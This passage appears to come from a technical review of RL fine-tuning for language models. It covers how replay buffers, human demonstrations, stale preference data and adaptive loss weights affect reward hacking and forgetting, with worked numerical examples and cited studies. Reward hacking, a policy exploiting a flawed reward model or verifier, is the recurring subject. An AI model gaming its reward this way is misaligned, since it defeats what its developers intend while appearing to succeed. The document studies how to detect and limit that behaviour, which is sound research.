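Ferbach and colleagues prove that adding real data in every round keeps the divergence bounded, but this doesn't necessarily remove the hack. If half of each round's data were human answers (60% A, 40% the low-scoring answer C), the hack would settle at about 29%. Eliminating it would take more than about 71% human data. A replay buffer changes more gradually because it keeps early successes alongside later ones, but the same scorer selects them all.

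Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, tested whether real data protects a model from a corrupted selector. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures. Simulated users preferred some kinds of object to others, and an attacker reversed 20% of their judgements, chosen to do the most damage. Without real data, the generator ended up producing mostly the kinds that users liked least. Mixing in real photographs brought its output closer to the mix of objects in the photographs, but not closer to what the users wanted.

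Wei and Zhang's result fits the argument that outside data can limit the damage from a bad selector without supplying the correct reward. The evidence is indirect, though, because they retrained an image model instead of running on-policy RL, and they studied deliberate sabotage instead of a flaw the policy discovered.

No published study appears to compare replay with human data in the same RL run under a flawed reward. Countdown-Code would be a good place to run one, because its true reward takes little compute to calculate. The study would mainly compare a replay buffer with the same number of human solutions, measuring hacking rates at equal true reward. A third run, with replay limited to responses that pass the true check, would show how much of any difference came from stored hacks.

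For now, replay is a sensible choice when the verifier is well audited and the main problem is forgetting on the training task. If the reward is learned or the verifier is doubtful, a person should check stored successes before the policy trains on them repeatedly, starting with problems the policy rarely solves. This adds human judgement and takes less work than writing new demonstrations.

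## How the age of demonstrations and preference data matters

A preference dataset collected last week can go out of date during a single RL run if the policy starts writing answers unlike any in it. This problem mainly affects preference data, whereas calendar age can make any dataset less useful. Text from 2015, for example, may describe software that nobody uses any more. Calendar age is sometimes an advantage, though, because a language model is very unlikely to have written text from 2015.

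### How a reward model loses accuracy

Suppose people like summaries best at 200 words, and a summary's quality falls with the square of its distance from that length. The model before RL writes summaries of 50 to 150 words, and people compare pairs of them. The longer summary is better in every pair, so a simple reward model that gives points for length ranks them all correctly. RL then makes the summaries longer. If lengths are spread evenly over each range, the results are:

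| Length of the policy's summaries | Pairs ranked correctly | Average true quality (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| 50–150 words | 100% | −1.08 |
| 100–200 words | 100% | −0.33 |
| 125–225 words | 88% | −0.15 |
| 150–250 words | 50% | −0.08 |
| 200–300 words | 0% | −0.33 |

The reward model is no better than chance by the time the summaries are at their best. Further training makes the summaries worse while the reward keeps rising. More comparisons of the original summaries wouldn't help, because every one of them would favour the longer summary.

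In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that preference pairs from the SFT model can produce the wrong reward model for later stages of training, even if the number of pairs is unlimited. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the parameters that best fit the SFT model's responses generally differ from those that best fit the current policy's.

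Reward model errors may be hardest to notice just outside the training data, which is the region a drifting policy reaches first. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that accuracy fell as test examples moved away from the training set, and that reward models were overconfident about responses just outside it. Their confidence was better calibrated on responses much further away than on familiar ones.

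Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked a preference model's accuracy as the policy trained. They took four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, and relabelled all the pairs using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model on those labels and used it to judge the policy's new responses. Its agreement with the larger model declined over 4,000 training steps as the policy moved away from the original pairs.

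Distance may not explain the whole decline. If a policy's responses to the same prompt become more alike during training, they become harder to rank. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the helpfulness reward model matched annotators' preferences on 80.7% of pairs in which they found one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs in which they saw almost no difference.

### Old judgements, fresh responses

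In offline training, a developer trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, as in DPO. In online training, the developer first fits a reward or preference model to the pairs and then uses it to judge new responses from the policy. The human judgements are equally old in both cases.

Tang and colleagues found that online training gave better results than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Both methods eventually over-optimised.

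To find out why, they saved every pair of responses and its label from an online run, then used the pairs for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the pairs were shuffled, they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The policy therefore seems to benefit from training on responses while they still resemble its own.

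Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the final online policy. Its responses were very good and the newest available, but they were far from what the SFT policy would produce, and training on them improved that policy only slightly. Datasets in which at least one response per pair came from the SFT policy worked better.

Tang and colleagues used a contrastive loss called IPO instead of PPO, and no humans judged the final policies. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), reaches a similar conclusion with PPO and other algorithms, and adds a condition. They trained language models with rewards that depended only on length, so they could calculate the true reward exactly.

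- When the shortest responses scored best, which the starting model rarely produced, sampling more often from the current policy gave faster learning and a higher true reward.
- When responses of average length scored best, sampling frequency hardly mattered.
- When they also skewed the preference pairs towards very short responses, unlike most of the starting model's own, frequent sampling gave an even larger advantage in the proxy reward.

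A run that refines what the model already does can therefore tolerate older samples than one that has to make rare behaviour common. Tajwar and colleagues also found that PPO performed about as well with eight updates per batch of samples as with one, perhaps because it ignores samples that have become too unlike what the policy now produces.

### What fixed preferences must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap between online and offline training through coverage. A reference model covers a policy π with constant C if

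$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ \le\ C$$

If the preference pairs come from the reference model and the learned reward has mean squared error ε on that model's responses, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most on the order of C√ε. For DPO, C must hold for every possible policy. For online RL with a KL penalty of weight β, C only has to hold for policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference model, where R is the largest absolute reward the reward model can give.

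The difference arises because DPO can move probability to a response that appears in no preference pair without changing the loss, as an earlier example showed. On-policy training samples that response, and the KL penalty penalises it.

The online guarantee is weaker than it may appear. With rewards of up to 5 and a β of 0.05, it permits a KL of 200 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can grow exponentially with the KL. The theory is more useful for showing which term DPO lacks than as a guarantee.

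Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds that term:

$$\max_\pi\ \ -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;D)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

The DPO loss uses the fixed preferences in D. The KL term uses new responses from the policy, which need no labels and no reward model. The team tested HyPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge:

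| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The model trained with HyPO wrote better summaries than the one trained with DPO and drifted less, and its KL stayed lower over five passes through the data. Its win rate was still lower than PPO's. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training with DPO on UltraFeedback's machine-written responses lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These experiments measured answer quality and drift but didn't test separately for reward hacking.

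### Collecting new preferences

The obvious remedy for stale preferences is to collect new ones, as Meta did for Llama 2. Annotators compared responses in weekly batches, including responses from the latest models before each new round of tuning. Meta trained five successive versions this way and collected about 1.4 million comparisons. It warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without examples from the current policy.

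Meta also kept its old data. It mixed in some comparisons from a Pool of about 1.5 million in public datasets, whose responses mostly came from other models or from people. It saw no harm from them and thought they might help prevent reward hacking. This was a developer's working practice, so we can't tell from it how leaving out the old pairs, or the new ones, would have affected the results.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) made that comparison on a small scale in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of 1,000 prompts each. In each round, the latest policy generated new response pairs, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the labels. They then reset the 410-million-parameter policy to the SFT model and trained it with PPO.

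With pairs from the first round alone, the true reward collapsed once the KL passed about 200 nats. Every version that used later pairs avoided the collapse. Keeping the pairs from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it used four times as much data as keeping only the newest pairs. At a fixed dataset size, a mixture of rounds did slightly better than the newest pairs alone.

Old pairs were still useful, and there was no sign that they misled the reward model. One likely reason is that the policy restarted from the SFT model in every round and passed again through the region where the early pairs were accurate. They may help less if the policy never returns to that region. But continuing from the previous policy was also risky, because Wolf and colleagues found that better reward models couldn't fix a policy that had already over-optimised badly.

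### Correcting a stale reward model without new labels

Several groups have tried to update the reward model without new human labels. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the original pairs but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

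They retrain the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples. They also reset the reference model for the KL penalty to the current policy, reasoning that the reward model is now accurate for that policy's outputs.

On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. The gains on chat were about 3 points. An 8-billion-parameter reward model both labeled the training data and judged the outputs. With GPT-4.1 nano in both roles, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

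The reweighting may contribute little to the improvement. Exact weights would vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A pair with a weight of 485 million then counts only about 2% more than a pair with a weight of 1. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, moving the KL reference raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain over PPO therefore came without any correction to the reward model. The method is also a poor example of a fixed anchor, because its reference moves along with the policy.

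Reweighting can't supply missing information either. In the summary-length example, no weighting of pairs of 50- to 150-word summaries would reveal that people dislike 300-word summaries.

Other methods update the reward model using the policy's latest responses. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts a reward model trained on old preferences to the policy's current responses, and reports faster learning and better generalisation. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model scores a group of new responses, sets aside the ambiguous ones, labels the rest good or bad, and trains on those labels. Neither method adds human judgements of the new responses. If the reward model already gives a hack a high score, training on its own labels could strengthen the mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator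 that adapt to each other can converge on the same shortcuts unless something outside the loop constrains them.

Human data can provide that constraint. *CoRe* (2026) trains a video reward model to rank pairs of real videos correctly, and updates it five to ten times for every update of the video generator. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew during training with a fixed reward model but stayed near zero with the updated one. According to the paper, equal scores don't guarantee equal quality. The fixed dataset therefore anchors the generator as well as the reward model, through a term that pulls the generated videos' internal features towards those of preferred real videos.

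### Why demonstrations age differently

A demonstration records a person's answer to a prompt. It is just as valid after the policy changes, so an imitation loss can still use it.

A preference pair records only that one response was better than another. Once the policy no longer produces either response, the pair affects training only through how the reward model generalizes from it to other responses. If that generalization is wrong, RL will push the policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates most. Stale preferences can therefore lead the policy far from anything in the data, while demonstrations can only pull it toward the demonstrated responses.

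DPO gives old pairs a further weakness. Its gradient for a pair is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

where σ is the logistic function. With β at 0.1, a pair whose log-ratios already differ by 50 nats in the right direction has a weight of only 0.7%. This can happen even when the policy now gives both responses a tiny probability and writes something else entirely. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preferred responses in the fixed dataset did become less likely during training, and the fall was steepest offline.

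Another of their experiments supports the idea that imitation tolerates old data better. When they replaced the contrastive loss with an imitation loss on the better response in each pair, offline training on the shuffled responses from an online run matched the online run, which it had mostly failed to do with the contrastive loss. Offline training on the original dataset still did worse than the online run on most tasks, so the content of the data still affected performance even though its order no longer did.

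Demonstrations become stale once the policy can write better answers, because continuing to imitate them would hold it back. Meta stopped collecting them at 27,540, after comparing 180 human-written answers with the SFT model's and finding that the model's were often competitive. It then moved its annotation effort to preferences. Preferences stay informative for longer if someone keeps collecting new ones, because people can often still judge a policy's answers when they can no longer write better ones.

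### Old text and changing facts

The best evidence on calendar age comes from pretraining. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in order from May 2013 to July 2024. Some models were trained on only the newest release at each step. Others drew half of each step's training data from older releases, or drew equally from all the releases so far.

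The table compares their log-perplexity with that of a model trained on all the releases at once. Lower is better, and an increase of 0.1 means about 10% higher perplexity. Except in the second row, the tests match the date of the training data.

| Test text | Newest release only | Half old text | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, current month | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Web pages, earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
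| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Old text almost eliminated forgetting of earlier web pages, and it helped with mathematics and NumPy, a long-established numerical library. But it made the models worse at Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and at PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016, after much of the old text was written. Giving each release an equal share of the budget also left the newest one with less than 1% by the end.

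The date of a web archive only roughly indicates the age of its contents. Even without replay, knowledge of a given month's Wikipedia often peaked in models trained on web pages archived years later. Facts that people keep repeating need less protection than the table's second row suggests.

These experiments are relevant to pretraining-loss mixing, which uses the same loss on the same kind of text, although they used no RL and perplexity doesn't measure reward hacking. An anchor of old web pages would probably preserve the policy's skill in mathematics and general prose while pulling it towards outdated programming advice. Li and colleagues' results support choosing the date of anchor text separately for each subject.

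People's preferences also change over the years. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research in which older preference data get exponentially less weight. This kept the error bounded when preferences drifted, whereas standard DPO got worse. With a half-life of six months, for example, a two-year-old judgement would have one sixteenth of the weight of a new one. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping all the data worked best, because their simulated judge's preferences never changed. Old judgements deserve less weight when people's opinions have changed, as they might on political topics or on the tone they want from an assistant, but not merely because the policy has changed.

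### Machine-written text in human datasets

Data collected before language models were widely used are more likely to be entirely human work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

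Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a language model, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that their estimate may not apply to other tasks. It is also more than three years old. Models have since become better and far more widely used, so the temptation to use them is greater, though some data suppliers may now check more carefully. A recent dataset may therefore not be human-written, even if the developer paid people to write it.

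A policy trained with an imitation loss learns to reproduce the mix of writing in its dataset. Suppose people use a stock phrase in 5% of their answers and a language model uses it in 50%. If the model wrote 40% of a supposedly human dataset, the phrase appears in 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23% of the answers. An anchor meant to keep the policy's writing human would then pull it towards using the phrase more than four times as often as people do.

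The age of the data matters most when the anchor is meant to preserve human style or provide evidence from outside the training loop, especially if the workers who produced the data used a model related to the policy and with similar tendencies.

Text reliably dated before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the most likely to be human-written, though GPT-3 and automatic translation were already in use. For new demonstrations, developers can record keystrokes, as Veselovsky and colleagues did in their Mechanical Turk study, or have people write under supervision. Preference labels are harder to check because a label is a single choice, with no text for a classifier to examine, and a worker who asks a chatbot which response is better leaves few traces. The Mechanical Turk study covered only writing, so it didn't measure how often workers use chatbots to choose labels.

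### A test of age alone

None of the experiments above varies only the age of an anchor dataset during on-policy RL. Wolf and colleagues come closest, but they varied the age of the reward model's data and used simulated judges. Two experiments would fill most of the gap.

To test how preference data ages as the policy changes, a researcher could save the policy at steps 0, 500 and 1,000 of a run. The same annotators would compare equal numbers of response pairs from each checkpoint, on the same prompts. The researcher would fit a reward model to each set of comparisons and use each model to continue training from step 1,000, once with an imitation loss on a fixed set of human demonstrations and once without it. This would show how much accuracy reward models lose when their preference data comes from earlier checkpoints, and whether demonstrations can compensate for that loss.

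Testing the effect of calendar age requires a different design, because new data differ from old data in both facts and authorship. A researcher could take questions that people answered before November 2022 and collect two new sets of answers, one from people working under supervision and one from a language model. The three sets should match in length and rated quality, and each would serve as the anchor in otherwise identical runs. Comparing the old and new human answers would isolate the effect of the date, and comparing the new human answers with the model's would isolate the effect of authorship.

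Both experiments should measure forgetting as well as reward hacking at equal true reward. The second should also test questions whose correct answers have changed since 2022. Judges would need to examine about 700 responses per policy to reliably distinguish a 10% hacking rate from a 15% one. Each dataset would also need several runs, because identical settings can produce quite different policies.

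## Setting the weight and the timing

The effect of an anchor weight depends on the relative sizes of the anchor and reward gradients, so a weight of 0.1 may have almost no effect in one run and overwhelm the reward in another. A few trial batches are enough to measure both gradients.

### Gradient sizes

Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the RL loss and $g_D$ the gradient of the imitation loss before weighting. The anchor's pull, as a fraction of the reward's, is

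$$\rho=\frac{\gamma\,\|g_D\|}{\|g_R\|}$$

If the RL gradient has a norm of 0.2 and the imitation gradient a norm of 1.0, a coefficient γ of 0.1 gives the anchor half the pull of the reward (0.1 × 1.0 / 0.2 = 0.5), although γ alone suggests a tenth. Because the pull also depends on the gradient norms, the coefficients alone don't show whether InstructGPT's term, weighted at 27.8, pulled harder than Shen and colleagues' replay term, weighted at 0.1.

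The ratio also changes during a run. GRPO's gradient tends to shrink as the policy improves on its prompts, because there are more groups in which every response passes. If the RL norm fell to 0.02 and the imitation norm stayed at 1.0, the same γ of 0.1 would make the anchor's weighted gradient five times as large as the RL gradient.

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) combined GRPO with a DPO loss on 128 demonstrations. The two gradients often differed so much in size that balancing them required exhaustive tuning of the coefficient. One cause is that DPO uses the log-probability of a whole response, while GRPO works token by token.

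In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a loss for matching a frozen teacher model and found that the RL gradient was about 1,400 to 13,000 times as large as that of the teacher-matching loss. They tried GradNorm, which automatically equalises the two gradient norms, but it cut the RL weight almost to zero and training reward fell behind that of plain GRPO. Equalising the norms is therefore not a neutral default. A gradient can be small because the policy already agrees with the data, and then there is little reason to magnify it.

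The angle φ between the two gradients matters as well. Adapting Jiang and colleagues' calculation to the objective used here, a small gradient step changes the two losses by

$$\Delta L_D\approx-\eta\,\gamma\,\|g_D\|^2\left(1+\frac{\cos\varphi}{\rho}\right),\qquad \Delta L_R\approx-\eta\,\|g_R\|^2\,(1+\rho\cos\varphi)$$

where η is the step size. With ρ at 0.5, the imitation loss keeps falling unless the cosine drops below −0.5. As long as ρ is below 1, the anchor can slow the reward's improvement but cannot reverse it, at least for small steps. With the RL gradient 5,000 times as large and equal coefficients, a cosine of −0.0002 is enough to make the imitation loss rise even though the policy is training on it. A cosine near zero can also hide conflict, because agreement at some tokens cancels disagreement at others. Jiang and colleagues found conflict at about 40% of tokens.

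Multiplying the whole objective by a constant matters much less than changing the ratio of the anchor loss to the RL loss, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, adapts its steps to the size of the gradient. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two training runs on programming tasks whose gradient norms differed by a factor of 7.6, and their test scores rose almost identically. This no longer holds when the trainer clips the total gradient. If a spike in the anchor's gradient triggers the limit, the trainer shrinks the RL gradient too.

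Noise increases the gradient norm of any single batch, which can distort the measurement. Suppose the true RL gradient has a norm of 0.1 and noise raises it to 0.2 on one batch. Averaging the gradients of ten batches before taking the norm gives about 0.11, which changes the anchor's pull in the first example from 0.5 to nearly 0.9.

Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes an early PPO recipe that mixed in pretraining text. Giving that text too large a coefficient considerably impeded learning from the reward model, while too small a coefficient barely reduced the alignment tax. The team also needed far more pretraining data than PPO data for the mix to work. With the team's reward model, a KL penalty of 0.04 was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not code and mathematics. These findings are now mainly of historical interest, but the two symptoms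 are still useful for recognizing a coefficient that is too large or too small.

### Constant and decaying weights

The simplest schedule keeps γ constant, but this has worked badly when the demonstrations were meant to teach a new task. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) reports that adding an imitation loss at a constant weight of 1 gave lower rewards on school mathematics than RL alone.

The best-known decaying schedule comes from robotics. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, open a door, hammer a nail and turn a pen. They collected 25 demonstrations per task. For the first three tasks, people wearing a sensor glove gave the demonstrations in virtual reality. Turning the pen was too hard for people without a sense of touch, so those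 demonstrations came from a policy already trained by RL.

Their method, demonstration-augmented policy gradient, starts with imitation and then adds the demonstrations to every RL update. At iteration k, each demonstrated action a in situation s has the weight

$$w_k(s,a)=0.1\times0.95^k\times\max_{(s',a')}A(s',a')$$

where A is the advantage and the maximum runs over the policy's latest actions. Multiplying by the largest advantage keeps the anchor roughly in proportion to the RL signal, which removes some of the scale problem. The factor of 0.95 halves the weight about every 13.5 iterations. Rajeswaran and colleagues reasoned that the demonstrations are at least as good as the policy's actions at first, but would hold it back once it has caught up.

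The method reached 90% success at moving the ball after the equivalent of 5.8 hours of robot time, compared with 98 hours for RL from scratch with a hand-designed reward. Hammering took 6.1 hours instead of 50. The policies also coped better with objects of unfamiliar size and weight, and their movements looked more human. But the comparisons were with RL from scratch and with a different demonstration method, so they don't show how much the extra term added to the initial imitation. The method became widely used in research on robot hands. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), later work on real hardware used 20 demonstrations to cut training from 4–7 hours to 2–3.

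CHORD applies a similar decay to language models. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, minimise

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

The overall scale hardly matters, so this is equivalent to setting γ = μ/(1 − μ). In the mathematics runs, μ fell from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps and then stayed there, so γ fell from 9 to about 0.05. Holding μ constant at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.02 gave lower rewards than the decay, and even 0.02 brought no significant improvement over GRPO alone.

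A second version keeps μ at 0.1 and weights each demonstrated token by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the policy assigns to it. Both versions start from an instruction-following Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and use 5,000 demonstrations generated by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Training | Competition maths (AMC) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Length of maths answers, in tokens |
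|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.8% | 24.7% | 659 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1% | 45.8% | 1,423 |
| Best SFT checkpoint, then GRPO | 58.4% | 51.3% | 4,830 |
| CHORD, decaying μ | 60.8% | 43.3% | 6,081 |
| CHORD, token weighting | 62.5% | 56.2% | 2,444 |

Both versions improved mathematical accuracy. With the decaying weight, however, the policy's answers became almost exactly as long as DeepSeek-R1's, which averaged 6,132 tokens, and the policy finished with a lower general-knowledge score than plain GRPO.

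Token weighting avoids much of this copying, but it would work poorly in an anchor against drift. A token with a 50% chance under the policy gets a weight of 0.25, while one with a 0.1% chance gets 0.001. If RL has made a human way of answering rare, this weighting does very little to bring it back, which removes one of the main advantages of an imitation loss over a KL penalty.

Decaying the weight on the human data makes sense when the data is there to teach a task, because it is no longer useful once the policy has learned that task. Reward hacking and forgetting, however, often get worse as training goes on, and an anchor can't limit them if its weight has already decayed. A developer who wants protection from drift needs a weight that stays high or can rise again.

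### Weights that respond to the run

Several methods set the weight from measurements made during training. In one experiment on tool use, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preset decay with μ = max(0, τ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward and τ is a threshold. Accuracy was 78.1% with a threshold of 0.5, 75.6% with a threshold of 0.7, and 77.1% with GRPO alone. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule to weight a different extra loss, which trains the agent to predict its next observation. The weight is 1 minus the ratio of the average return to the maximum.

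Rules like these are dangerous when the anchor is meant to prevent reward hacking. A policy that finds an exploit earns a higher proxy reward, so the rule lowers the anchor's weight. With τ at 0.5, an exploit that raised the average reward to 0.9 would switch the anchor off.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, use gradient noise instead. They choose the μ that brings the noisy mixed gradient closest, on average, to a target mixture:

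$$\mu^*=\frac{\alpha\,\Delta^2+\sigma_R^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma_D^2+\sigma_R^2}$$

Here α is the share of imitation in the target, Δ² is the squared distance between the two true gradients, and σ_R² and σ_D² are the noise variances of the RL and imitation gradients. With α at 0.2 and the other three at 1, μ is 0.4. If σ_R² rises to 4, μ rises to 0.7, so the update gives demonstrations more weight when rewards are erratic. In practice the method estimates these quantities from statistics that are easier to compute, adjusts α according to the policy's KL, and limits how fast μ can change.

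It scored 65.8% on AMC, compared with 62.8% for a controller that used KL alone and 62.5% for CHORD. The study trained on machine-written mathematics solutions and measured accuracy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is no longer optimal when the reward is systematically wrong rather than noisy. In reward hacking, the reward is usually systematically wrong. If nearly every response uses a successful exploit, rewards vary little, and the formula treats RL as the more reliable signal.

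In the DPO loss that Yan and colleagues use, the weight in the gradient shrinks automatically as the policy learns to favour the demonstration over its own response. The weight should grow again if RL later makes the demonstration less likely or the policy's own response much more likely, but they used the loss to teach mathematics and did not test it against drift.

### A limit on the loss on human data

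The most natural schedule for an anchor starts from how much drift is acceptable. The developer sets a limit, $L_{\max}$, on the imitation loss on human examples that the policy never trains on. At regular intervals, the trainer then updates the weight:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \gamma+s\,(L_{\text{held-out}}-L_{\max})\big)$$

Suppose the loss is 2.00 nats per token before RL, the limit is 2.05 and the step size s is 0.5. If γ is 0.10 and the loss reaches 2.15, γ rises to 0.15. If the loss stays there, the next check raises γ to 0.20. Once the loss falls to 2.03, γ starts to fall by 0.01 per check. If the loss never exceeds the limit during a run, γ eventually reaches zero, which removes the anchor.

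In the three-response example, holding the imitation loss at a target works better than keeping γ constant. When the hack's proxy reward was 2, a γ of 1.25 was just enough to eliminate it, and the imitation loss at that optimum was about 0.73. If the policy then found a version of the hack with a proxy reward of 5, that version would get 71% of the probability if γ stayed at 1.25. Holding the loss at 0.73 would instead raise γ to about 4.1 and keep the hack's probability below 5%.

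No published study appears to have used loss on held-out human data in this way during on-policy RL, but parts of the approach appear in separate papers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) formulates RL with a constraint and an adjustable multiplier for each pair in a fixed preference dataset. For supervised training, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) adds a penalty that applies only when the loss on unwanted responses falls below a limit.

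The method could fail in several ways. If the policy starts memorising the anchor data, its loss on held-out examples can rise. The rule would then increase γ and make the memorisation worse, so γ needs a maximum. If the policy learns to exploit the reward on prompts unlike the human data, this might never affect the held-out loss, and γ would stay at zero. The held-out set is also no longer an independent check once it is used to set γ, so the final evaluation needs another set of human examples.

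A reasonable starting limit is the loss before RL plus the largest rise seen in pilot checkpoints that people judged harmless. A limit that is too tight would block useful changes, because a policy can become less likely to write what people wrote by writing something better.

### Imitate first, or mix throughout?

A developer with a set of demonstrations can also finish supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them before RL begins. Many papers from 2025 reported that mixing SFT with RL worked better than this sequence. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT models in earlier studies.

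The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, trainers split each batch into micro-batches and add up their gradients. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory, the optimiser received only the first micro-batch's gradient. With eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the examples would have had no effect. The other bug averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the results, which gives too much weight to tokens in batches with little text. If one batch has 100 tokens with a loss of 2 and another has 900 with a loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but the bug gives 1.5.

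Fixing the averaging raised the SFT model's score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1. Fixing the optimiser alone raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The optimiser bug affected only the SFT baselines, because the mixed methods ran on different software.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 46,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The corrected sequence was SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO, and Limozin and colleagues averaged its results over three runs. They reran two of the mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and used the scores for SRFT and HPT that those methods' developers reported.

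| Training | Mathematics, six benchmarks | Other subjects, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT (mixed) | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT (mixed) | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| ReLIFT (mixed), rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| LUFFY (mixed), rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 |

In mathematics, the corrected sequence beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points. SRFT, a mixed method, remained 2.6 points ahead in science and general knowledge. This is only thin evidence that mixing preserves breadth, because the other three mixed methods in the table scored below the sequence on those subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining, the sequence's lead was much wider, averaging 43.7 on five benchmarks against 21.5 for the best mixed method.

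The short version of the sequence also needed about half as much computation as LUFFY. SFT taught the model to solve many problems before RL began, so RL had a useful reward signal from the start. The Llama model began RL with about 60% of the available reward, a level the rerun mixed methods never came close to.

CHORD seems to contradict this, since it beat SFT followed by RL. But Zhang and colleagues built their SFT baselines with LLaMA-Factory, which Limozin and colleagues list among the affected packages. Nobody appears to have checked whether the bugs influenced those runs. CHORD also used far fewer demonstrations and started from a model that already had its own style of answering, so mixing may still help in that setting.

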